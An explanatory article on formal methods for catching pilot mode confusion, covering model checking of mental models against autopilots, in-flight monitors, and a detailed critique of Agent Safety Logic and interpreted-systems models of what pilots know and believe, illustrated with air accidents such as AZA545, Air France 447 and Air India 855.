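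The searches are fast because the models leave out nearly everything, including exact altitudes, climb rates and the pilot's attention. Rushby doesn't know whether the model matches the real MD-88 autopilot and presents it only as an illustration of the method. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined the exhaustive search with simulation to find such surprises early in design.

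### The smallest model that is still safe

No pilot can learn every state of an autopilot, so designers need to know how much a mental model can leave out. Heymann and Degani compute this from the machine and the task. Their example is a car transmission with eight internal states in three gears. The driver has to know which gear is engaged and which one comes next. Pushing the lever up from low gear usually leads to medium, but it leads straight to high if the transmission has shifted by itself into its third low-gear state.

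A display that shows only the gear is therefore inadequate. Splitting low gear into two display modes does not fix the problem. Heymann and Degani checked that display and also found an error state, in which, after one automatic shift, the driver expects high gear and gets medium.

Their algorithm starts by marking every pair of states that belong to different gears, because the driver has to distinguish them. It then marks every pair that the same event takes to a marked pair, and repeats this step until there are no new pairs to mark. One state in the user model can represent several machine states if no two of them form a marked pair. For the transmission, the resulting model has five states and keeps all three low-gear states separate. Some machines have several smallest models, so the designer can choose among them. Heymann and Degani admit that the models their algorithm produces are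 not necessarily intuitive, so the smallest model may not be the easiest to learn.

*Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) starts from expert judgement instead. It defines a *minimal safe mental model* as the simplest model that doesn't endanger safety or efficient operation. At the time, Javaux was conducting a study for Airbus to find such a model for the A340 autopilot. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots received a questionnaire covering all 268 possible mode transitions. They rated how important it is for the pilot to know each condition of a transition, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very).

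The minimal model keeps the conditions with an average rating above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. For engaging both autopilots at once, this reduces nine conditions to five. The pilot has to know about the two buttons, the speed limits and the approach mode, which must be armed or engaged. The model omits the limits on pitch and bank.

The experts agreed on some transitions but differed widely on others, and averaging their ratings can hide the disagreement. If three of the seven rate a condition 4 and the other four rate it 1, the average is 2.3, and the model omits a condition that three experts consider very important. The experts also relied on their memory of incidents and accidents, and Crow and colleagues report that this approach missed a known surprise on the A320.

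In that case, the pilots are descending steeply on approach. As Airbus recommends, they have selected the higher altitude to which they would climb if they abandoned the landing. They extend the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed below the aircraft's current speed. To protect the aircraft, the autopilot changes to a mode that heads for the selected altitude, and the aircraft begins to climb. This happened several times in airline service before Airbus offered a different protection, which reduces the rate of descent instead.

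Crow and colleagues reproduced the surprise in Murφ with six variables and about ten rules. They also proposed adding the experts' ratings to the program so that it could test mental models of different sizes against the autopilot and find the smallest safe one. This would catch omissions that experts overlook, if the model of the autopilot is right. They intended the method for use during design and had not yet applied it to the A340.

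### The comparison in flight

The same comparison could run as a monitor, because the state of the mental model depends only on past events, and an aircraft can record these. In Rushby's example, the pilot's expectation is a past-time formula:

expects level-off = (not arrived and not disarmed by the pilot) since armed by the pilot

The monitor would update this value with every observation. After each pilot action, it would check whether the value agrees with the autopilot's mode. On the record of the simulator flight, it would produce the following verdicts:

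| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed? | Pilot's model expects a level-off? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet, the captain selects 5,000 and engages vertical speed | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| At about 4,000 feet, the captain pushes the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot changes mode | Capture | No | Yes | Consistent |
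| A tenth of a second later, the captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | Yes | Mismatch |

The aircraft was then roughly 900 feet below its assigned altitude. The captain had just selected a climb rate of 4,000 feet per minute, so an alarm at this point would have left about 14 seconds to react. Without one, the captain noticed the problem only as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet.

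NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* describes a related program the agency developed to follow what crews do. The program contains a model of the preferred way to operate the system, predicts the crew's next activities from the current situation, and compares each action with those predictions. Callantine (2000), in *Online Analysis of High Fidelity Simulation Data*, ran it in real time on simulation data. Callantine (2002), in *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, applied it to flight data from a NASA Boeing 757, where it detected actual crew errors.

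These tests show that a program can keep a model of crew activity synchronized with flight data. But CATS models what the crew should do, whereas a mental model concerns what the crew expects to happen, and a pilot who follows the procedure can still be wrong about its effect.

A more basic limit of the proposed monitor is that its formula uses only the machine trace, so it would give the same verdict on both flights of AZA545. A mismatch means that a pilot with the assumed model would now be wrong. That is a good reason to draw attention to the mode, but it isn't evidence about the actual pilot.

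Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* separates two main causes of surprise that need different remedies: an inadequate mental model, which is a training problem, and inadequate information about the automation's current state. Even with a good model, the pilot has to find the relevant information, attend to it, interpret it correctly and combine it with what they already know. A state machine that takes in every displayed event represents a pilot who has done all of this, so it misses surprises that come from a false belief about the current mode.

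### Pilots' actual models

The comparison also requires a mental model as input. At design time, a plausible one is enough. Rushby argues that the aim is to find error-prone designs, so a mismatch with a natural expectation is worth investigating whether or not any particular pilot has that expectation. A plausible model is not enough for a monitor in flight, because its alarm is useful only if the pilot on board has the expectation.

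Pilots' mental models probably differ from the manual's model. Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation report, which found that many pilots poorly understand aspects of the autopilot's modes. The report attributes this partly to training that emphasizes pushing the right buttons over building accurate mental models. Moses and Shamo note that mental models also evolve with repeated use and may come to include unproven inferences.

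*Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* (Hutchins, 2007) followed pilots through their first 18 months on the Airbus A320. The pilots first mastered the "selected" modes, in which they set the targets. The "managed" modes, in which the flight computer sets the targets, came later, and the pilots' models of the more complex managed modes were still changing at the end. Fifteen pilots took part in the first interviews and seven in the last, so the study provides little evidence of how common each misunderstanding is. A slide on the same research, *After 18 months in service*, adds that the pilots knew when to expect problems but still lacked clear and complete models of the system.

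Hutchins measured changes in pilots' mental models by how often the pilots used certain terms and how similarly they used pairs of them. This method can show that a model is changing, but it doesn't produce a state machine to run beside an autopilot. Javaux's questionnaire does produce transition rules, but the rules describe what experts think pilots need to know. Wang and Pinto conclude that extracting an accurate mental model from an operator is still difficult.

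*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) avoids interviews by learning the state machine automatically from simulations of human cognition, using an algorithm called L\*. The algorithm queries the simulated person, builds a state machine that fits the answers and revises it whenever it finds a counterexample. The automation then uses the state machine to predict the person's behaviour. A simulation can answer any number of queries from the same starting point, whereas a real pilot would get tired and learn from the questions. However, the state machine can only be as realistic as the simulation, so someone still has to compare it with real people.

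If a monitor uses the training-manual model instead, it can go wrong in two ways. It can raise false alarms: if the manual omits a quirk of the autopilot, the monitor warns every pilot who encounters it, including those who know about it from experience. These false alarms are a nuisance and may affect how much pilots trust the monitor. The monitor can also miss a pilot's misunderstanding. When the manual describes the quirk correctly, the monitor's mental model matches the autopilot and no alarm sounds, even if the pilot never learned about the quirk or has forgotten it. This second error is more dangerous because the pilot gets no warning of their own misunderstanding.

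One remedy would be to use several mental models at once. Rushby mentions a proposal by Javaux and Peter Polson that people simplify their models predictably, by dropping the parts they rarely use. A designer could simplify the manual in the same way to obtain likely variants of the pilot's model. For pilots who have changed aircraft, Rushby suggests running the model of the old type, such as the A320, against the new one, such as the A340, to find the differences that training should stress. A monitor could also keep these variants and discard those that the pilot's actions contradict.

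Different mental models often lead to the same actions, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the simulator, a captain who knew that the autopilot disarms the capture could have flown the climb the same way up to the last row of the table. The only action that suggested the actual captain didn't know this was turning the wheel without rearming the capture, and by then the climb no longer had a limit.

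## Knowledge and belief as logical operators

The pilot of flight AZA545 who missed the label understands the autopilot but has a false belief about its current mode. To put this into a specification, a designer needs symbols for what the pilot knows and believes. Logicians write K(p) for "the pilot knows that p", B(p) for "the pilot believes that p" and ¬p for "not p", where p is any statement, such as "rate mode is active". Operators can be nested, so B(K(p)) means "the pilot believes they know that p".

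Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe used these operators to analyse four air accidents. They worked on paper, long after the accidents. Ahrenbach later proposed a monitor based on the same ideas. Their logic has drawn detailed criticism.

### Possible worlds

A *possible world* is one complete way things could be. For each world, a model lists the worlds compatible with what the pilot knows there, and those compatible with what the pilot believes there. The two operators then have exact definitions:

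- K(p) is true in a world if p is true in every world compatible with what the pilot knows there.
- B(p) is true in a world if p is true in every world compatible with what the pilot believes there.

Two worlds are enough for flight AZA545. The autopilot is in rate mode in one and in capture mode in the other.

| World | Compatible with the pilot's knowledge | Compatible with the pilot's beliefs |
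|---|---|---|
| Rate (the actual world) | Rate, Capture | Capture |
| Capture | Capture | Capture |

In the actual world, the pilot believes that capture mode is active, because it is active in the only world compatible with their beliefs. They don't know it, because the Rate world is compatible with their knowledge. The actual world is always compatible with a person's knowledge, since nobody can know something false. Beliefs can exclude the actual world, which is how the model represents a false belief.

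In the world in the second row, capture mode is active and the pilot knows it. The actual pilot can't rule out being in that world, so they also don't know that they lack this knowledge.

Even analysts who use the operators sometimes confuse them. Johnson's *Analysing Operator Error* formalises a maintenance error that led to the near loss of a Boeing 737 in England in 1995. A controller hadn't consulted the task cards for an inspection before going to a remote hangar. In Johnson's formula, this was because he knew the cards were in the hangar, but the investigators wrote only that he may have expected them to be there. An expectation can be wrong, so the formula should use B.

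### The axioms and logical omniscience

The standard logics of knowledge and belief consist of a few principles.

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(p → q) → (K(p) → K(q)), and the same for B | Whoever knows that p implies q, and knows p, also knows q |
| Truth | K(p) → p | Whatever the pilot knows is true |
| Consistency | B(p) → ¬B(¬p) | The pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite |
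| Positive introspection | K(p) → K(K(p)), and the same for B | Whoever knows something knows that they know it |
| Negative introspection | ¬K(p) → K(¬K(p)), and the same for B | Whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it |

A further rule, necessitation, states that the pilot knows and believes everything that the logic can prove.

The usual logic of knowledge, S5, includes truth and both kinds of introspection. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces truth with consistency. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) describes S5 as by far the most prominent logic of knowledge but calls negative introspection "clearly invalid for humans". The pilot of AZA545 is a counterexample to negative introspection. Jaakko Hintikka, who introduced a logic of knowledge and belief in his 1960s book *Knowledge and Belief*, had already rejected it.

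Distribution and necessitation together make the pilot *logically omniscient*, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they know. Suppose the flying pilot on Air France 447 knew that the aircraft was in alternate law and that alternate law has no stall protection. These logics then imply that he knew he had no stall protection. A startled pilot may well know both facts and fail to draw the conclusion, but no set of possible worlds can represent this, because if both facts are true in every compatible world, the conclusion is too.

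Hintikka softens the assumption by reading K(p) to mean that the person could come to know p from what they currently know. This reading may suit someone with plenty of time to reason, but a handover can leave the pilot less than a minute.

### Agent Safety Logic

The project began with a master's thesis, *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, which treats pilot error as a failure of the human component of an information system. Ahrenbach and Goodloe's version of the logic keeps the standard axioms for belief. For knowledge it keeps truth and positive introspection but omits negative introspection. Two axioms connect knowledge and belief:

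- K(p) → B(p): the pilot believes whatever they know.
- B(p) → B(K(p)): whoever believes something believes that they know it.

The second axiom describes a person who has no doubts, so a pilot who thinks that capture mode is active but is not certain violates it.

The logic also has an operator for safe action. S(p, a) is true in a world if the condition p is true there and a "safe" step leads to a world in which the pilot performs the action a. The safe-action axiom is

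a → B(S(p, a))

In words, a pilot performs an action only if they believe that it is safe, which includes believing that its condition is true.

Ahrenbach and Goodloe first applied the logic to Air India flight 855, which crashed in 1978. The captain's artificial horizon, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, wrongly indicated a bank to the right. He responded with a steep bank to the left. Let p be "all the artificial horizons show a steep right bank" and let a be "the captain commands a steep left bank". The proof, slightly rearranged, has nine lines:

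| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬p | Fact: only the captain's instrument showed a right bank |
| 2 | a | Fact: the captain commanded a left bank |
| 3 | ¬K(p) | Line 1 and the truth axiom |
| 4 | B(S(p, a)) | Line 2 and the safe-action axiom |
| 5 | B(p) | Line 4, because S(p, a) includes p |
| 6 | B(K(p)) | Line 5 and B(p) → B(K(p)) |
| 7 | ¬B(¬K(p)) | Line 6 and the consistency of beliefs |
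| 8 | ¬K(¬K(p)) | Line 7, because the pilot believes whatever they know |
| 9 | ¬(¬K(p) → K(¬K(p))) | Lines 3 and 8 |

The captain didn't know that all the horizons showed a right bank, and he didn't know that he didn't know it. Ahrenbach and Goodloe therefore attribute the crash to a failure of negative introspection, and suggest improving negative introspection to prevent such accidents.

The step from line 2 to line 5 depends entirely on the safe-action axiom, and the cockpit conversation fits that axiom poorly. Alves and colleagues, who examined the logic in an appendix to their ARIAS study, report that the captain said his horizon had "toppled", a pilot's word for a failed gyroscope. His colleague answered that his had toppled too, because it showed a left bank, although that reading was correct. After hearing this, the captain may believe that the aircraft is banking right, but he is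 unlikely to believe that all the horizons agree.

Ahrenbach and Goodloe applied the same proof to two 1996 accidents, replacing p and a with other statements. Birgenair flight 301 had taken off with a wasps' nest in one of its Pitot tubes. On Aeroperu flight 603, maintenance tape covered the static ports, the openings that sense the outside air pressure. A general theorem covers all the cases: whenever a pilot performs an action whose safety condition is false, negative introspection fails for that condition.

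Alves and colleagues object that both crews knew their instruments were faulty but couldn't fly safely without air data, a situation for which nobody had certified the aircraft. If this is right, line 8, ¬K(¬K(p)), is false for these crews. Since lines 2 to 8 derive it from the action alone, it would follow that the crews never acted. The axiom doesn't account for the fact that pilots in the air have to do something with the controls, even when no option seems safe.

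Ahrenbach and Goodloe assess safety all things considered, so a risky action can count as safe if it averts something worse. But correct air data is then no longer a condition for the action, so the proof has no false condition to start from.

### Actions with safety preconditions

Agent Safety Logic treats an action as a statement that is true or false at a given moment. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018) develops a successor, Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, in which an action turns one set of possible worlds into another. This approach comes from the study of communication. If one person asks another whether the aircraft is in rate mode, anyone listening can infer that the person asking doesn't know and thinks the other person does. A pilot's control input can reveal the pilot's beliefs in the same way.

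Every action a in this logic has two preconditions. One states when the action is possible, and the other, its *safety precondition* safe(a), states when it is safe. The formula ⟨a⟩q means that the pilot can perform a with q true afterwards. The new safe-action axiom is

⟨a⟩q → B(⟨a, safely⟩q)

Ahrenbach's case studies use it only with a statement q that is true in any event. The axiom then amounts to a simpler rule, that whoever performs a believes safe(a). An observer, who may be a colleague or a computer, can apply the rule in three steps:

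1. Identify the pilot's input and look up its safety precondition.
2. Infer that the pilot believes the precondition.
3. Compare the precondition with the instruments. If it is false, the pilot has a false belief, and by the same steps as for Air India 855, negative introspection fails.

For Air France 447, Ahrenbach carried out the analysis in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The logic needs statements that are either true or false, so the model divides each instrument's scale into ranges, such as cruising speed and three degrees of "slow". Just after the autopilot disconnects, the model contains the following values:

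| | In the model of Flight 447 | Safety precondition of a hard nose-up input |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control law | Alternate | Normal |
| Left airspeed display | Very slow | Cruising speed |
| Standby airspeed display | Very slow | Cruising speed |
| Right airspeed display | Cruising speed (assumed, because the recorder did not store it) | Cruising speed |

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up hard. The rule implies that he believed everything in the right-hand column, including that the aircraft was in normal law, a mode that would have protected him from a stall. Ahrenbach proved this failure of negative introspection in Coq, along with a general theorem that covers any input and any instrument readings.

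Ahrenbach calls the belief in normal law the only explanation for the pilot's inputs. The BEA was less sure, and also considered that he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast or followed the guidance bars. The proof cannot show which explanation is right, because it derives the belief that the analyst wrote into the safety precondition. The other entries in the column are also doubtful. The crew identified a problem with the airspeed within about ten seconds, but the flying pilot kept pulling back. Applied to those later inputs, the rule would imply that he still believed all three displays showed cruising speed.

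The method seems to work better when a single mode matters. Asiana flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco in 2013, and three passengers died. The captain had reduced thrust while the autothrottle, which would have protected the airspeed, was off. Ahrenbach derives from this input that the captain believed the autothrottle was on, a typical mode confusion. Ahrenbach also analysed Copa flight 201, which crashed in 1992 after its captain rolled hard to the right in response to a faulty artificial horizon.

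Two safety requirements come out of this work:

- ¬safe(a) → K(¬K(safe(a))): if the action is unsafe, the pilot knows that they do not know it to be safe.
- ¬safe(a) → K(¬safe(a)): if the action is unsafe, the pilot knows that it is unsafe.

Requiring the pilot to know that the action is unsafe is the stronger requirement. Someone who knows that a condition is false also knows that they don't know it to be true, but the reverse doesn't always hold. For example, a pilot who sees two airspeed displays disagree may know that they don't know their speed without knowing which display is wrong.

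Ahrenbach proposed a runtime monitor that would compare each control input with the current instrument readings. If the input's safety precondition were false, the monitor would infer which readings the pilot had missed and dim the less important displays until the pilot corrected the input. Ahrenbach wrote that a prototype was under construction but reported no tests.

Such a monitor would not need to represent the pilot's mental states to decide when to raise an alarm, since "the pilot performs a and safe(a) is false" refers only to inputs and instruments. The logic helps choose which information to show the pilot in response. It would not help before the handover on AZA545, when neither pilot touches a control and there is no input from which to infer a belief. It also treats the inference from input to belief as certain, whereas in a statistical estimate an input would only make a belief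 more likely.

### The critique in the ARIAS appendix

Alves and colleagues rebuilt Agent Safety Logic in PVS, another proof checker. PVS accepted the Air India proof, but they found the result unconvincing for several reasons.

They think a false belief explains the accident more simply. Lines 1 and 5 already establish that the captain believed something untrue, and the remaining lines add only a statement about what he knew of his own ignorance. A false belief is also the more informative diagnosis, because in this logic negative introspection fails with every false belief but also with a lucky guess. A pilot who correctly believes that capture mode is active, but without grounds that amount to knowledge, doesn't know that it is active and doesn't know that they don't know.

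The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. If the problem is a false belief, the automation should remove the source of that belief or challenge the action. Air India 855 had several correct sources of attitude information, which the captain did not consult. Alves and colleagues expect that automated diagnosis would handle disagreements between sources better than pilots do. They argue that it would have detected the faulty air data on Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603 early enough to abandon the take-off.

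Another objection is that the logic doesn't connect an action with its condition. If p were "today is Christmas Day", every line of the Air India proof would still follow, provided the crash happened on another date. The proof would then attribute the crash to the captain's failure to know that he didn't know it was Christmas.

Alves and colleagues also question the combination B(K(p)). Very little in an aircraft is certain enough for a pilot to know it in the strict sense, so they see no reason to model a belief about knowledge when a plain belief would be enough.

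Their most technical objection concerns the missing axiom. Blaming four accidents on a lack of negative introspection looks contrived, they write, in a logic that leaves negative introspection out. Yet putting it back has a worse effect, because it makes knowledge and belief coincide:

1. Suppose that B(p).
2. Then B(K(p)), by the axiom B(p) → B(K(p)).
3. Then ¬B(¬K(p)), because beliefs are consistent.
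4. Then ¬K(¬K(p)), because the pilot believes whatever they know.
5. Negative introspection states that ¬K(p) → K(¬K(p)). Since K(¬K(p)) is false, ¬K(p) must be false as well, so K(p).

Every belief is therefore knowledge. Since all knowledge is already belief, the two are equivalent. By the truth axiom, every belief is then true, and the logic can no longer describe a pilot who is wrong about the mode. The conflict appears in the two worlds of AZA545, where negative introspection would require the Rate world to be compatible with the pilot's knowledge in the Capture world as well. The pilot would then not know that capture mode is active even in the Capture world, and B(p) → B(K(p)) would fail.

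Alves and colleagues blame this result on the axiom B(p) → B(K(p)), which they consider nonstandard and in need of more justification. Ahrenbach's later remarks on negative introspection partly answer the charge of contrivance, since there are independent reasons to omit a principle that people plainly violate. But these remarks don't explain why the principle's failure should count as the cause of an accident, given that most violations must be harmless if people violate it all the time.

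The appendix mentions the compromise of requiring negative introspection only for true statements. Alves and colleagues didn't examine its effect, but step 5 of the proof above would work whenever p is true, so every true belief would become knowledge, including the lucky guesses. False beliefs would remain possible, and the Air India proof would still be valid.

In the 2024 paper, Ahrenbach points out that the standard logics KD45 and S5 become contradictory if their language contains sentences that refer to themselves, such as "the pilot does not believe this sentence". Both of the pilot logics use KD45 for belief, so they share this problem. It matters little for statements about modes and airspeeds, which don't refer to themselves.

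Alves and colleagues conclude that the approach is not promising and instead sketch a state machine that combines a mental model with beliefs about the current state.

### An additional check of the safe-action axiom

The following check is not taken from the appendix or from Ahrenbach's papers. As Alves and colleagues transcribe it, the safe-action axiom is

Q → B(S(P, Q))

where P and Q can be any statements at all. Ahrenbach and Goodloe interpret the formula to mean that a pilot acts only if they believe the action is safe. Alves and colleagues call this interpretation "contentious", because nothing in the formula identifies Q as an action. The problem is more serious than that, because the axiom contradicts the consistency of beliefs:

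1. Let P be the falsehood "rate mode is active and not active", and let Q be the truth "rate mode is active or not active".
2. Q is true, so the axiom gives B(S(P, Q)).
3. S(P, Q) includes P, so B(P).
4. Everything follows from a contradiction. By distribution, the pilot therefore believes that rate mode is active and also believes that it isn't.
5. The consistency axiom rules this out.

The axioms contradict each other, so they allow no interpretations, rather than too many unintended ones, as Alves and colleagues concluded. Anything follows from contradictory axioms, so in this form neither the Air India proof nor the proof of a false belief that Alves and colleagues built on the same axioms establishes anything. PVS did not expose the problem because it checked that the conclusions follow from the axioms, not that the axioms are consistent. The proof that knowledge and belief coincide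 doesn't use the safe-action axiom, so it remains valid.

Ahrenbach and Goodloe intended the axiom to apply more narrowly, with Q standing for an action and P for the conditions under which it is safe according to a flight safety manual. If the axiom covers only these pairs, steps 1 and 2 are no longer possible, and the Christmas Day example is also excluded. However, Alves and colleagues report that the axioms do not use the definitions that set up this restriction. The restriction has no effect unless it is part of the axiom.

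The two worlds of AZA545 show that the restricted axiom is consistent. The action is waiting for the autopilot to level off, and its condition is that capture mode is active. In both worlds, the pilot waits and believes that capture mode is active. If waiting in the Capture world counts as a safe step, all the axioms of Agent Safety Logic hold in this model.

The dynamic logic builds in the restriction by giving each action its own safety precondition. This prevents the contradiction as long as no precondition is itself contradictory. But the dynamic axiom has two other flaws.

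One is that it doesn't separate what the pilot does from what the pilot could do. Ahrenbach reads ⟨a⟩q, where q is trivially true, as a record that the pilot performed a, but under the logic's definitions it is true whenever a is possible. The axiom therefore implies that the pilot believes every possible action to be safe. At most moments a pilot can push or pull the stick hard. If pushing is safe only in a stall and pulling is safe only outside one, the axiom implies that the pilot believes both that the aircraft is stalled and that it isn't.

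The other flaw is that the axiom covers every outcome q. When the flying pilot on Flight 447 pulled the stick, the aircraft remained in alternate law. If q is "alternate law is active", the axiom implies that he believed he could pull safely and be in alternate law afterwards. If he also believed that pulling doesn't change the law, he believed that the aircraft was already in alternate law. But the safety precondition requires normal law, so he also believed that the aircraft was in normal law, and his beliefs are inconsistent again.

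The published proof that the axioms fit the possible-worlds definitions has a gap at the same point. It assumes that the safe action really has every outcome the pilot expects from it. The axiom requires the converse, that the pilot expects every outcome the action really has, and this fails when the pilot has a false belief about the mode.

Both logics become usable if the axiom is cut back to the rule that the case studies need:

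the pilot performs a → B(safe(a))

Since safe(a) is false, this yields a false belief in one step, without the knowledge operator. The rule is an empirical claim about pilots. Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603 suggest that it fails when a crew has no action left that it believes is safe.

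## What displays let a pilot know, and beliefs that can be wrong

In the two-world model of flight AZA545, the analyst decides which worlds the pilot cannot rule out. In an *interpreted system*, the design of the aircraft and its displays determines this instead. Halpern, Moses and colleagues developed the framework, mostly for networks of computers, and Moses and Shamo applied it to people who supervise machines.

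### Runs that look the same

At each moment, the pilot has a *local state*, which is all the information available to them. It includes what the displays show and, if the analyst chooses, what the displays showed earlier. The automation and the environment also have local states, and the three together form the *global state*. A *run* is one possible history of the system, written as a sequence of global states.

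The pilot knows p at a given moment if, across all possible runs, p is true whenever the pilot's local state is the same as it is at that moment. If the local state includes everything the displays have shown, p has to be true in every run that would have looked the same to the pilot so far.

Suppose that an aircraft has a display that shows only whether the autopilot is on, and that three runs are possible:

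| Run | What happens at step 1 | Display at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Stall protection at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Nothing | On, on, on | On |
| Turbulence | Turbulence disconnects the autopilot | On, off, off | On |
| Ice | Ice blocks the Pitot tubes, which disconnects the autopilot and disables stall protection | On, off, off | Off |

In the Ice run, the pilot doesn't know that stall protection is off, because the Turbulence run, where it is on, looks the same to the pilot. In the Quiet run, the pilot knows that protection is on although no instrument shows it, since protection is on whenever the autopilot is.

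Engineers could add a message at step 2 of the Ice run announcing the loss of protection. The pilot would then know about the loss at step 2, but not at step 1.

They could also build an autopilot that stays on in turbulence, which would remove the Turbulence run. The Ice run would produce the same trace and display as before, but the pilot would know from step 1 that protection is off. To determine what the pilot knows, a monitor therefore needs a model of the other runs the design allows, as well as the trace.

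With such a model, the monitor can keep a list of the aircraft states that are consistent with what the display has shown. At each step it replaces every state on the list with its possible successors and deletes those that would produce a display different from the actual one. The pilot knows p if p is true in all the states that remain. If the designers forget a possible failure, the list is too short, and the monitor records the pilot as knowing things that the pilot doesn't know.

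The need for alternatives also means that design-time checks take a lot of computation. Engineers often check large systems by sampling random runs, but *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics* reports that this method loses much of its advantage when a property contains a knowledge operator.

This definition describes what a display makes it possible to know. On Air France 447, the failure messages included the switch to alternate law, so the flying pilot counts as knowing that stall protection was gone, whether or not he took the message in. The mode label appears on both flights of AZA545, so both pilots count as knowing the mode, including the one who never read it. An analyst can restrict the local state to what the pilot noticed, but that requires finding out what the pilot noticed.

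### Listing the operator's conclusions

The definition also makes the pilot logically omniscient. Moses and Shamo avoid this by listing what the operator can conclude in each local state. They build the list in three steps:

1. *Explicit knowledge* is what the interface shows, such as "flaps not fully extended" and "landing gear up".
2. *Automatic knowledge* adds what a trained operator sees at once, such as "the aircraft is not configured for landing".
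3. *Deductions* add the results of a fixed set of rules from the operator's mental model. One rule might be that a pilot on final approach in an aircraft not configured for landing has to abandon the landing.

The operator applies each rule once and cannot use the conclusion of one rule as the premise of another. The operator knows only the statements on the list, even if other statements follow from them. For example, a pilot sees the message "alternate law". If the mental model contains the rule that alternate law means no stall protection, the list includes "no stall protection". If the analyst leaves the rule out, the pilot sees the message but misses its meaning. No set of possible worlds can represent a pilot in that state.

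The drawback is that the analyst has to write every rule by hand. Because one rule's conclusion can't trigger another rule, the conclusion that a hard pull on the stick could now stall the aircraft needs its own rule, which starts directly from "alternate law". The analyst also can't use the list to distinguish a pilot who never learned a rule from one who learned it but is too startled to apply it. Moses and Shamo assume that the operator reads the display correctly and draws every listed conclusion instantly.

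An operator's list can also contain false statements. If a car's low-brake-fluid light has failed, the driver concludes that there is enough fluid even when it is low. Moses and Shamo call a system *sound* if everything on the operator's list is true in every run, and *adequate* if, in addition, the list reveals every unacceptable state. Their example of an inadequate display is a single "wheels up" light for the landing gear. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, so the pilot can't tell whether the aircraft is ready to land.

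They prove that in a sound system the operator also knows everything on the list in the possible-worlds sense. The list depends only on the operator's local state, so any item on it is also on the list in every situation that looks the same to the operator, and soundness guarantees that the item is true in all those situations. Possible-worlds knowledge is therefore an upper limit on what training can achieve. If a dangerous run and a safe one look the same to the operator, no additional rule will help the operator tell them apart, and the display has to change.

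Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine never registered the correction. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready to treat, but the machine used the old values. The screen looks the same when the machine has processed the correction, so no list can be both sound and adequate. They show that an indicator showing whether the machine has processed the new data would solve the problem. They did this analysis on paper, long after the accidents.

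Their formal proof compares two runs by the current screen alone. The runs reach that screen differently, because in the safe run the machine first reports that it is ready to treat with the original data. An operator who remembered the earlier screens could tell the runs apart, so the proof depends on leaving memory out of the local state.

The logic in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) makes a similar division for belief. Explicit beliefs are the items stored in an agent's belief base, and implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them.

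### Beliefs that lag behind the aircraft

Moses and Shamo left the distinction between knowledge and belief to future work. One way to add belief to an interpreted system is to rank the situations that look the same to the pilot by how plausible they are, as Friedman and Halpern do in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. The pilot then believes p if the situations where p is true are more plausible than those where it is false. If turbulence disconnects the autopilot far more often than ice does, a pilot in the Ice run will wrongly believe that stall protection is on.

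False beliefs can also come from bad assumptions. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, describes a self-driving car built to assume that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its sensor confuses the two colours at a distance, so the car mistakes a slow oncoming vehicle for a fast one and expects to be able to turn safely. Rakow's framework is for designing such machines and models their beliefs, not a person's, but a pilot can go wrong in the same way.

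Alves and colleagues represent beliefs more simply, as variables in a state machine. They start from the comparison of an autopilot with a mental model, with one change. The mental model receives the pilot's beliefs about the aircraft's state, which may be out of date, instead of the state itself. They tried this on a drastically simplified version of Flight 447, using the SAL model checker. Their model of the flight has three modules that move in step.

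The *aircraft* module records the state of the autopilot, Pitot tubes and stall protection, whether the instruments conflict, and whether the aircraft is level, diving or stalled. Blocked tubes disconnect the autopilot and disable the stall protection, and the instruments may then conflict. If the stick is back while the protection is off, the aircraft may stall.

The *pilot* module includes the pilot's belief about the autopilot, which can be out of date because the pilot may do nothing at any step, including the one at which the autopilot disconnects. Two other variables record whether the pilot believes that protection is on and whether the pilot believes that it is off. These two variables may or may not change when the pilot notices that the autopilot is off. A rule named "whoops" lets the pilot pull the stick back if the instruments conflict and the pilot believes that the autopilot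 is off and protection is on.

The *observer* module checks that the two beliefs about protection fit together.

Alves and colleagues asked SAL whether the aircraft can stall while the pilot's beliefs pass the observer's check. It found a way in four steps:

| Step | Aircraft | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level flight, autopilot and protection on | Believes that both are on |
| 1 | The Pitot tubes block; autopilot and protection go off | Notices nothing |
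| 2 | The instruments conflict | Notices that the autopilot is off, still believes that protection is on |
| 3 | No change | Pulls the stick back |
| 4 | Stalls | Believes that protection is off |

The pilot's beliefs are finally correct at step 4, but this doesn't help because the model has no rule for releasing the stick. The model describes how a false belief can lead to a stall, but not how the pilot could recover.

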